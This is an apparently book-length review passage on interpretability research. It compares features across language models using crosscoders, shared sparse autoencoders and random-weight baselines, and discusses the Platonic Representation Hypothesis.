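Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary. But Claude 3 Sonnet was fine-tuned from the base model, so this result doesn't compare two separate training runs.

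Another preliminary experiment used one crosscoder trained on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share features, and so did the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared more features with each other than with the smallest.

### Two biases in the count

Two properties of the loss affect how many features look shared, and they work in opposite directions.

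The first favours sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature is penalised twice but also reduces the error in two models. Suppose representing a property lowers each model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 per model. A feature exclusive to one model then improves the loss by 2, and a shared feature improves it by 4. The crosscoder learns both kinds if it has room for every property, but prioritises shared features if it doesn't.

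They tested this on artificial data. With 4,096 features for 450 true properties, exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones. With 1,024 features for 700 properties, exclusive features became active more often, apparently because each had to represent more to be worth including. They saw the same pattern in real models, where exclusive features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to unrelated things. A real crosscoder has far fewer features than it would need to represent everything, so it probably leaves out many differences between the models.

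The form of the penalty also affects whether features are shared or exclusive. If the crosscoder treated a feature's two directions as one long vector, a feature of length 1 in both models would have a penalty weight of √2, or 1.41, instead of 2. This lower penalty would favor shared features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version produces no exclusive features.

The second bias makes shared features look exclusive. Suppose that a property has strength c_A in one model and c_B in the other whenever it is present, and that a feature contributes g_A and g_B to the two reconstructions. The loss on such a token is

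(c_A − g_A)² + (c_B − g_B)² + λ(g_A + g_B)

If a property has strength c in a model, the best contribution to that model is c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a property of strength 1 in A and 0.2 in B gets a contribution of 0.8 in A and 0 in B. Its relative decoder norm is 1, so it appears exclusive to A although both models represent it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

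They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared property with separate features for each model. A shared feature of length 1 in both models has a penalty weight of 2. Two separate features, each of length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have the same total weight and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 penalty does not favor merging them.

To measure how often this happens, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. For each one, they measured how well its chat direction, scaled by the best constant, could account for the base model's reconstruction and for the error left by that reconstruction. A feature truly absent from the base model should account for little of either. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test.

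They then trained a crosscoder on the same models with the BatchTopK rule, which has no penalty on length and under which each copy of a feature takes up one of the limited active places. This crosscoder had far fewer features that appeared exclusive to one model, and most of them passed. Much of the apparent difference between the models had therefore come from the earlier sparsity rule.

### Crosscoders on separately trained models

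Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers by training a BatchTopK crosscoder with 131,072 features on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Hardly any feature was completely exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

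This could mean that the models have almost everything in common, or that the loss hides the differences. Experiments on artificial data at least partly support the second explanation, because crosscoders consistently learned exclusive properties later in training than shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model in advance. A feature reserved for Llama can't contribute to Qwen's reconstruction, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

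With 5% of the features reserved in this way, the new crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as the standard one. Reconstruction quality therefore doesn't show how many features should be shared, at least within this range.

Reserved features don't necessarily represent real differences. On the artificial data, the new design found more of the exclusive properties but also put more shared ones in the exclusive group. For the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, and had Claude 4.1 Opus judge whether the two models' answers changed in the same way.

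By this test, a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism were both highly exclusive. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The result also depended on the dictionary seed. With 5% reserved, the Qwen feature appeared in all three runs, but the Llama feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direction matching the Qwen feature, and add that Llama may well represent the concept of agreement with the party.

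Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried to isolate the effect of architecture by comparing the third layers of two five-layer models, one a mixture-of-experts model (MoE) and the other dense. An MoE splits each feed-forward layer into smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, while a dense model uses the whole layer for every token. Both models were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, and had the same number of parameters active per token.

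A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates sharing. This is weak evidence, because even perfectly matching features in separately trained networks usually have directions with a cosine similarity near zero.

The remedy Chaudhari and colleagues used has the same problem. Following Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, they designated some features as shared in advance, gave them a lower penalty and required each to have the same direction in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy. For separately trained models, it would be more natural to rotate one model's activations into the other's coordinates first, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* did when it moved a dictionary between Pythia models. Earlier work set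 the penalty on shared features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one, but this gave Chaudhari and colleagues poor reconstructions, and they had to raise it to about 0.7 times. The mismatch in coordinates may be the reason.

Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, with these counts:

| Group | Range of Δ | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the MoE | 0–0.3 | 910 | 4% |
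| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Exclusive to the dense model | 0.7–1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The 82% depends heavily on the cut-offs, because the values did not form three separate groups as they do for fine-tuned models. A feature counts as shared here if its shorter direction is at least 60% as long as its longer one, whereas Minder and colleagues required 80%. The dense model has more than three times as many exclusive features as the other model. However, this is only one pair of small models, and there was no second dense model to show how large a difference a change of network seed alone would produce.

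### Four model families in one dictionary

A crosscoder can't show whether two models would activate a feature on the same tokens, because the models share one activation for each feature. Another design gives each model its own feature activations. In one version, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (USAE; Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), one model's activations go through its encoder, and each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from the result. *SPARC* (2025) instead makes all models use the same set of active features on each input. Both methods were built for networks that process images, or images and text.

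*SharedSAE* adapts these ideas to four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models come from different developers and have different tokenizers. Gemma is 1,152 dimensions wide and the others are 2,048. The dictionary has 32,768 features, 128 of which are active on each token. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the dictionary has as many parameters as four separate SAEs. The models share the numbering of the features and, during training, the choice of which features are active.

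**Aligning the text.** One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment algorithm, which extends one by Jiralerspong and Bricken, moves through all four token sequences in parallel. If the next tokens contain the same text, it matches them. If not, it adds a token to whichever model's stretch of text is shortest, and repeats until all four stretches agree. It keeps each model's activation at the last token of the stretch, by which point the model has processed the whole stretch.

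Aligning the models' tokens is usually easy on English web text. Of 4 million aligned stretches, 93% were a single token in every model, and the aligned positions made up 91–93% of each model's tokens. The few failures involved very long numbers and scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some tokenizers break into fragments.

**Choosing the active features.** Each model's encoder computes a vector of non-negative activations a_m. The joint rule selects the 128 features with the largest total in

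Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖

The division gives every model equal influence over which features are selected. Typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand between the models, and in an early test without the division, Gemma had 93% of the influence. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines the features used for all the models, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

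**Cross-reconstruction.** Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's vector x_m from that model's activations, and also from the activations of each of the other three. Apart from a small term that prevents dead features, the loss for N models is

L = (1/N) Σ_m E(x_m, x̂_m) + (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{m≠m′} E(x_m′, x̂_{m→m′})

Here E is the squared error divided by the squared length of the original vector, and x̂_{m→m′} is the reconstruction of model m′'s activations from those of model m, after rescaling. If feature 500 meant French in Qwen and arithmetic in Gemma, Gemma's decoder would reconstruct Gemma's activations poorly from Qwen's. The second sum penalizes this error, which pushes each feature towards one meaning across models.

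### The cost of sharing

The researchers compared the result with a separate SAE for each model and with the earlier methods, trained on the same text with the same dictionary size. In the table, "joint" means that the active features are selected using all four models together, and "alone" means that they are selected for each model separately. The last column measures how well the models predict text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means that the replacement does not worsen prediction, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than the average activation vector.

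| Dictionary | Explained variance, four-model mean | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, reconstructing other models | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | – | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, alone | 0.803 | 0.821 | – | 0.957 |
| SharedSAE, joint | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.749 | – |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, alone | 0.613 | 0.251 | – | 0.770 |
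| SPARC, joint | 0.732 | 0.631 | 0.663 | – |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | – | 0.882 |

The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs do. The unexplained share rises from 16.9% to 19.7%, an increase of about a sixth. The effect on prediction is also small.

The crosscoder's mean of 0.574 is low largely because of Gemma, since it explains 0.68 to 0.69 for each of the other three models. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained 0.817 with four times as many features and only two models to reconstruct, so 0.574 is not a general limit on crosscoders.

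The 0.749 figure for reconstructing other models is slightly inflated, because the rescaling uses information about the decoder's target vector. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, using a fixed scale for each model instead lowered the figure from 0.602 to 0.545.

### When each model chooses alone

If all models have to use the same active features, their activations will correlate even when the strengths are unrelated. Suppose that a feature is active on the same 0.4% of tokens in two models, and that its strengths on those tokens are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation s. Counting the zeros on all other tokens, the correlation is approximately

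ρ ≈ μ² / (μ² + s²)

If s is half of μ, the correlation is 0.8. Joint selection alone can produce this correlation, so a fairer test selects 128 features for each model separately and then checks whether the selections agree.

This test changes the ranking of the methods. With joint selection, the median correlation between models was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE's median was 0.785, while the medians for SPARC and USAE fell to zero. Separate SAEs with features matched afterwards had a median of 0.428. About 86% of SharedSAE's features had a correlation above 0.5, compared with 35% for the separate SAEs.

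SPARC's median correlation was zero mainly because three of its four models used many rare features that did not correlate across models. The fourth, Gemma, used only 7,719 features when each model's features were selected separately, while OLMo used 31,097. On the features that Gemma did use, however, its correlations with the other models were 0.74 to 0.77.

When two SAEs were trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds, their matched features had a median correlation of 0.77. This is about the same level of agreement as the shared dictionary shows across four models from different developers.

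However, letting each model choose its active features separately removes the forced agreement only at test time, after training has already pushed the encoders to agree. In the earlier version of the experiment, removing the cross-reconstruction term lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Much of the agreement remained, but the models still had to use the same active features during training.

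The median was 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which were not part of the dictionary's training text. The researchers conclude that the sharing is a property of the models, not the text. This test makes the dictionary's training text an unlikely explanation for the sharing, but the four language models may have learned from much of the same text.

**How many models use a feature.** The researchers also counted how often each model selects a feature when choosing alone. If n_m is the count for model m, the effective number of models is

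N_eff = (Σ_m n_m)² / Σ_m n_m²

The measure is 4 when all four counts are equal, 2 when two are equal and the other two are zero, and 1 when only one model uses the feature. The observed value was 3.88. Most of this balance only reflects similar frequencies, because the researchers still got 3.65 when they randomly paired features that were active about equally often.

The features chosen on individual tokens are better evidence. The four models had an average of 59 of their 128 features per token in common, whereas random pairing would give about three. The shared features alone explained 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128.

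All four models selected 10,776 features on at least 0.1% of tokens. Another 1,650 features reached that threshold in two or three models, and 1,144 reached it in only one. Most of the remaining 19,000 or so were too rare to reach it in any model. Many features seemed exclusive to one model only because the sample was small. Of those that seemed exclusive in 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did in 100,000.

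The researchers then examined the 66 exclusive features with the weakest evidence of sharing, using the encoders' activations before any selection. Only 24 of them, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. This percentage can't be used to estimate how much the models differ, because the loss rewards features that help to reconstruct all four. Properties that only one model represents may be part of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain.

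Separate descriptions of each feature, written from each model's strongest examples, agreed across all four models for 88 of 90 features. These features came from a group already chosen for being widely used and well correlated, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

The features' effects were much less similar across models. When the researchers added a feature's direction to each model's activations, the 30 tokens it promoted most had a typical overlap of 0.19 between models, compared with zero for mismatched features. Comparing tokens by spelling understates the similarity. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Still, the overlap is low, as it was for some matched features in the one-layer transformers.

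The decoder weights provide a check that does not depend on which features are active. In an earlier version of the dictionary, they had an SVCCA score of 0.34 and an RSA score of 0.31 between models, compared with 0.17 and zero for shuffled features. The features are arranged somewhat alike in the four models, but this is weaker evidence than the activations provide.

### What a good fit leaves open

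These results show that one dictionary can be fitted to several models with a small loss of accuracy, but not that each model would yield the same features if studied alone.

In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, SAEs trained separately on models A and B could learn sets rotated 60 degrees from each other, with no matching features. A joint dictionary would use the same set for both models and reconstruct each model's activations just as well. The models share the plane and the way their activations vary within it, but the joint training determined which three features were learned.

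The same limit applies to the most demanding test in *SharedSAE*. After training, *SharedSAE* kept the existing features fixed and attached new models, training only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for each. For Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its blocks, the fixed features explained 97% as much variance as the model's own SAE. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, they explained 101% as much.

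The features are therefore not specific to the original four models, and reusing their descriptions could save much work. But the new encoder learns to detect features already defined using other models. It can succeed whenever the new model's activations contain the necessary information, even if an SAE trained only on that model would have divided that information into different features.

Three training runs of the shared dictionary with different seeds differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance for each model. As with ordinary SAEs, similar accuracy doesn't show that the dictionaries contain the same features.

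## Whether recurrence comes from the network, the text or the method

Researchers who take recurrence as a sign that a unit is real rely on an argument with two premises:

1. Independently trained networks contain matching units.
2. What the comparisons have in common, such as the text and the kind of SAE, would not produce those matches without training.

Some researchers conclude that units recur across networks because they help to predict text, which is what both networks learned to do. The match counts support the claim that at least some neurons and dictionary features recur. Testing why they recur takes separate experiments, because a match rate doesn't measure the cause.

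### Rival explanations

The text used for the comparison could produce matches by itself. Two networks that process the same passage receive the same tokens at the same positions. If each network has a unit that responds to a particular token, the two units will correlate almost perfectly, even if neither network has learned anything.

Networks trained on the same text may also pick up the same quirks. For example, a feature for "pone" in the identifiers of PLOS ONE articles appeared in both of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformers. This explanation overlaps with the argument's conclusion, because predicting the Pile includes predicting its quirks. But it narrows that conclusion, since a unit that is useful for that text might not appear in a network trained on something else.

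Other possible causes are the token embeddings (the learned vectors that represent tokens at the input), the architecture, and the assumptions built into the SAE. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Source of the matches | Prediction for untrained networks | Change that should remove the matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for prediction | Few matches | Skipping the training |
| Text used for the comparison | Many matches, mostly for single tokens | Counting only units that depend on context |
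| Quirks of the training text | Few matches | Training each network on different text |
| Embeddings and architecture | Many matches between networks of the same design | Comparing different tokenizers and architectures |
| Design of the SAE | Many matches between SAEs of the same kind | Using another kind of SAE, or comparing neurons |

Networks with random weights can therefore rule out several of these explanations.

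### Interpretable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of them. One had the random weights from before training. In two others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embedding and unembedding matrices. The last kept its trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

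A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used them to judge whether tokens in new examples were marked correctly. For Pythia-6.9B, scores were similar with trained and random weights but near chance for the version without consistent tokens. In the smallest models, random weights gave noticeably lower scores than trained ones. Interpretable features therefore required consistent tokens, but they hardly required training in the larger models.

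The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

p_v is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v, across its strongest examples. H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. H rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The randomised models' features therefore mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

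Dictionary size may help explain why the gap between trained and random weights narrowed in larger models. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could have a separate feature for every token.

Heap and colleagues also used a simple model to show how structure in the input can survive random weights. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few directions plus noise:

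x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z contains their coefficients, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result is still a sparse sum because the coefficients z stay the same when the directions change. In simulations with a random two-layer network, the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether untrained transformers mainly preserve sparsity or add it.

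They cite an experiment on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They attribute this to the fact that words for particular concepts are rare in text, while a useful chess concept, such as a fork, is not necessarily rare on the board. They claim only that average interpretability scores can miss anything extra that SAEs learn from trained language models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

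A good explanation of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it in training. Heap and colleagues did not measure recurrence, however, because they never matched features between SAEs.

### Retraining dictionaries on a random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence on a randomly initialised GPT-2. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. They trained SAEs with different seeds on this one network, using the same settings as for the trained GPT-2, and matched the features by direction.

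On the trained network, a large share of features remained stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random network, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable, but many features had explanations that scored well.

This is good evidence that the SAE's design does not produce repeatable features from every input. The SAEs trained on the random network also shared a sparsity rule, a loss and an order of training data, but they still did not agree.

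It is less clear which property of the trained activations makes SAEs with different seeds find the same features. Training the language model may create distinct features that every SAE finds, or it may only make activations vary much more along some directions than others, which could push SAEs towards the same directions. One could test this by training SAEs on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the trained activations. McCann used such vectors to measure reconstruction, but not whether features recur across seeds.

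### Comparing a trained Pythia with a randomised one

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a version with random weights everywhere except the embeddings. They trained both sets on 100 million tokens with the same settings. The SAEs explained similar shares of the variance, averaging 0.75 for the trained model and 0.71 for the randomised one.

The two models' features had very low similarity scores, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filter. Lan and colleagues conclude that the similarity they found between trained models reflects the models' computations and not just the sparsity of text.

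With Lan and colleagues' own SAEs, only 2–4% of pairs remained even for two seeds on the same trained model. The 1% should be compared with that figure rather than the 20% in their main experiments, so randomising the weights reduced the share of surviving pairs by a factor of two to four.

The similarity scores are stronger evidence. Two seeds on the trained model had an average same-layer SVCCA score of 0.376, well above the scores against the randomised model. Keeping the trained embeddings is evidently not enough to make a random network arrange its features like a trained one.

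This test could easily have missed shared features for single tokens. It matched features on 40,000 tokens of text, fewer than the number of distinct tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Many tokens would have occurred once or not at all, leaving too little data to match the features that respond to them.

The comparison also leaves out the case that matters most for the second premise. Two untrained networks could share many features with each other but few with a trained network.

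### The missing control

The most direct test would be to train an SAE on each of two language models with independently randomised weights, then match the features by activation. No one seems to have published this experiment on language models.

The simple model of Heap and colleagues suggests how it could produce matches. Let z record which token is present. Two untrained networks with different embeddings and weights represent it as

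x₁ = A₁z + ε₁ and x₂ = A₂z + ε₂

where A₁ and A₂ are unrelated random matrices. The directions have nothing in common, but the coefficients z are identical. If each SAE recovers z, every feature has a counterpart with a correlation near 1, although neither network has learned anything. This extension to two networks is an inference, not a result that Heap and colleagues report.

The number of matching features would depend on which tokens have one. Suppose two SAEs each have one feature for each of 10,000 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. If each set of tokens were random, about 2,000 features, or 20%, would match. If both sets were the 10,000 most common tokens, all the features would match. SAE training probably favours common tokens, because representing them reduces total reconstruction error more than representing rare ones.

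The random GPT-2 experiment is evidence against a high match rate between SAEs trained on different random networks. Two SAEs trained on the same random network should match at least as well, yet most of their features did not recur. If each SAE had reliably recovered the tokens, both would have found the same features.

A larger dictionary might be more consistent across runs, though. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 features, so many tokens had to share features, and each run could group them differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also matched features by direction, and matching them by activation might give a different result. With 64 active features available to represent one token, two SAEs could split its vector into different directions but still have features that activate on the same token.

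A study of vision models comes close to providing the missing control. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar its responses to every pair of images were, then decomposed this table of similarities into 50 dimensions with non-negative values. One dimension might have high values for pictures of animals.

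Each dimension's score is its average squared cosine with its one-to-one matches in each of the other models. The score is adjusted for chance by shuffling the images, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Untrained networks scored near zero when compared with the trained models. When compared with each other, they scored 0.223, far above chance and almost the same as the trained models' median of 0.22. These two scores are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how varied each group of models is. Still, the results show that untrained networks can agree with each other while disagreeing with trained ones, the possibility that the Pythia comparison leaves open.

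One likely reason is that similar images remain fairly similar after passing through random layers. Repeated tokens could have the same effect in a language model.

Agreement between vision models can have other causes too. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted both activity in the visual cortex of macaques (r = 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). When they split each model's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of the human judgments and the other half 37%, with 33% expected by chance. The difference is small, but it is useful evidence that shared dimensions reflect properties of the objects, because the judgments come from outside the models. The recurrence studies of language models have no comparable outside check.

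The missing control would be fairly easy to run for language models, because Pythia's weights from before training are public. Ideally, it would also include networks whose random weights have the same variance as trained weights, since Heap and colleagues found that these resembled trained models more closely than networks with the original random weights did. Researchers could then compare match rates separately for features with low and high H.

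The result matters most for the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba. These mostly involve single-token features, which are the kind untrained networks are most likely to share. If untrained networks do share them, the evidence for convergence would depend on the more complex features, which matched less well.

### What the SAE's design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that an SAE's encoder architecture determines the possible shapes of a feature's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the feature is active. An SAE can represent a concept with one feature only if this region matches the region the concept occupies. Each kind of SAE therefore makes implicit assumptions about how concepts are arranged.

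A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, but the region where a TopK feature is active also depends on the other features.

Suppose two concepts lie in the same direction, at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU feature that points in this direction with an offset of −2 is active only for the farther concept, because 1 − 2 is negative and 3 − 2 is positive. A TopK encoder without offsets cannot separate them, because tripling the vector triples every feature's value and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the same features are active for both concepts.

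If two language models both contain this pair of concepts, TopK SAEs could merge the pair in each model and produce matching features. The match would reflect something real in both networks, but the concepts would appear as one feature instead of two because of the SAEs' design.

According to Bhalla and colleagues, ordinary SAEs also make the broader assumption that concepts are directions. They reconstruct each activation by adding non-negative multiples of these directions, so their reconstructions can be arbitrarily large. Another kind of dictionary treats concepts as points and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of them, so its reconstructions stay within a bounded region. Almost all recurrence studies of language models use directions, so they cannot show whether the same concepts would recur in a dictionary of points.

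TopK did not produce stable features from the activations of the untrained GPT-2, so its assumptions alone cannot explain why features are stable. They more likely determine which of the network's regularities become features and where one feature ends and the next begins.

A feature that recurs between a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE is therefore better evidence than one that recurs between two TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found large differences in stability between types of SAE, but measured agreement only within each type.

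In dictionaries trained on several models at once, such as *SharedSAE*, the training itself also rewards agreement.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Comparing language models with image models avoids some of these problems. An image model has no tokenizer and has never learned word patterns, so neither can explain why its representations resemble those of a language model. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, they converge towards the same representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from.

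They tested it on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with matching captions. For each item i, they found the k nearest images according to an image model and the k nearest captions according to a language model, and calculated the overlap:

s_i = |N_k^image(i) ∩ N_k^text(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means three of the ten nearest neighbours are the same. More capable language models agreed better with image models.

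In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with many more possible neighbours. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the average score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

With few items to choose from, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be another car because nothing else is closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the image model and a caption about the same make in the language model. The models then disagree, even though both matches are reasonable.

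Koepke and colleagues argue that scores far above chance do not show that image and language models have identical representations, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that scores rise with stronger language models but level off for recent ones.

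Agreement between models of the same kind remained stable as the number of items grew, so the criticism is not evidence against similarity between two language models. It does mean that the image-text comparison supports convergence on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that scores comparing whole layers, such as SVCCA and CKA, rise with a network's width and depth even if the representations are unrelated. For example, if two layers have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, canonical correlation analysis finds perfect correlations whatever the data. Depth raises the score when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

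Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with the scores that unrelated representations would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the increase in CKA and SVCCA with model size then largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on these local relationships.

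Koepke and colleagues think the surviving agreement is still only in coarse structure, although Gröger and colleagues call the measure local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, which is enough to cover a whole category. Repeating the corrected test with millions of items would help settle the disagreement.

Lan and colleagues compared each SVCCA score with the score for randomly paired features, so width is less of a problem for their scores.

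Neither version of the hypothesis predicts how many units recur, because a rotation preserves all neighbours and distances but can leave no matching neurons.

Even complete agreement between models would leave open whether they reflect a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring such a reality from convergence. It argues that one can also read the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim that models learn similar statistical models of whatever produces their data. Similarly, a recurring feature may be a useful summary of text without being one of a fixed set of features into which text divides.

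The paper suggests analysing what representations do in a task, since similarity alone may come from spurious correlations. Some matched dictionary features activate on the same text but change the models' predictions in different ways, so they would do poorly on such a test.

### Neurons as a test without dictionaries

Neurons are part of the language model, so an SAE can't have created the matches between them. The objections about the SAE's sparsity rule and its assumption that concepts are directions therefore don't apply to neuron match counts.

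Researchers have also compared neurons before and after training, a control that is missing for dictionary features. In the Pythia runs of Dravid and colleagues, 0.3% of neurons at 160 million parameters had a mutual best match before training, and 8.6% had one after. The number of matches before training was about as low as when they shuffled the text positions in comparisons between model families.

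Processing the same text with the same architecture therefore produces hardly any matching neurons alone. Nearly all the matches appear during training, which is the clearest support for the second premise in these experiments.

This result does not apply to dictionary features. In an untrained network, each neuron responds to a random mixture of tokens, and the mixtures differ between networks, so few neurons should match. An SAE is designed to undo such mixing, so it could recover the same tokens from both networks even if few of their neurons match.

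The number of neurons that recur still depends on the text and on the use of correlation. The rotation baseline of Gurnee and colleagues does not show why both networks formed a matching neuron.

The training text could also cause recurrence, especially of neurons that respond to a single common word. Quirks of a single text collection are a less likely explanation, given the many matches between Pythia and GPT-2. But both models learned largely from English, so they could still share neurons for common English words and phrases. Training networks on different languages, as Zhou and Salhan propose for dictionary features, would test this for neurons too.
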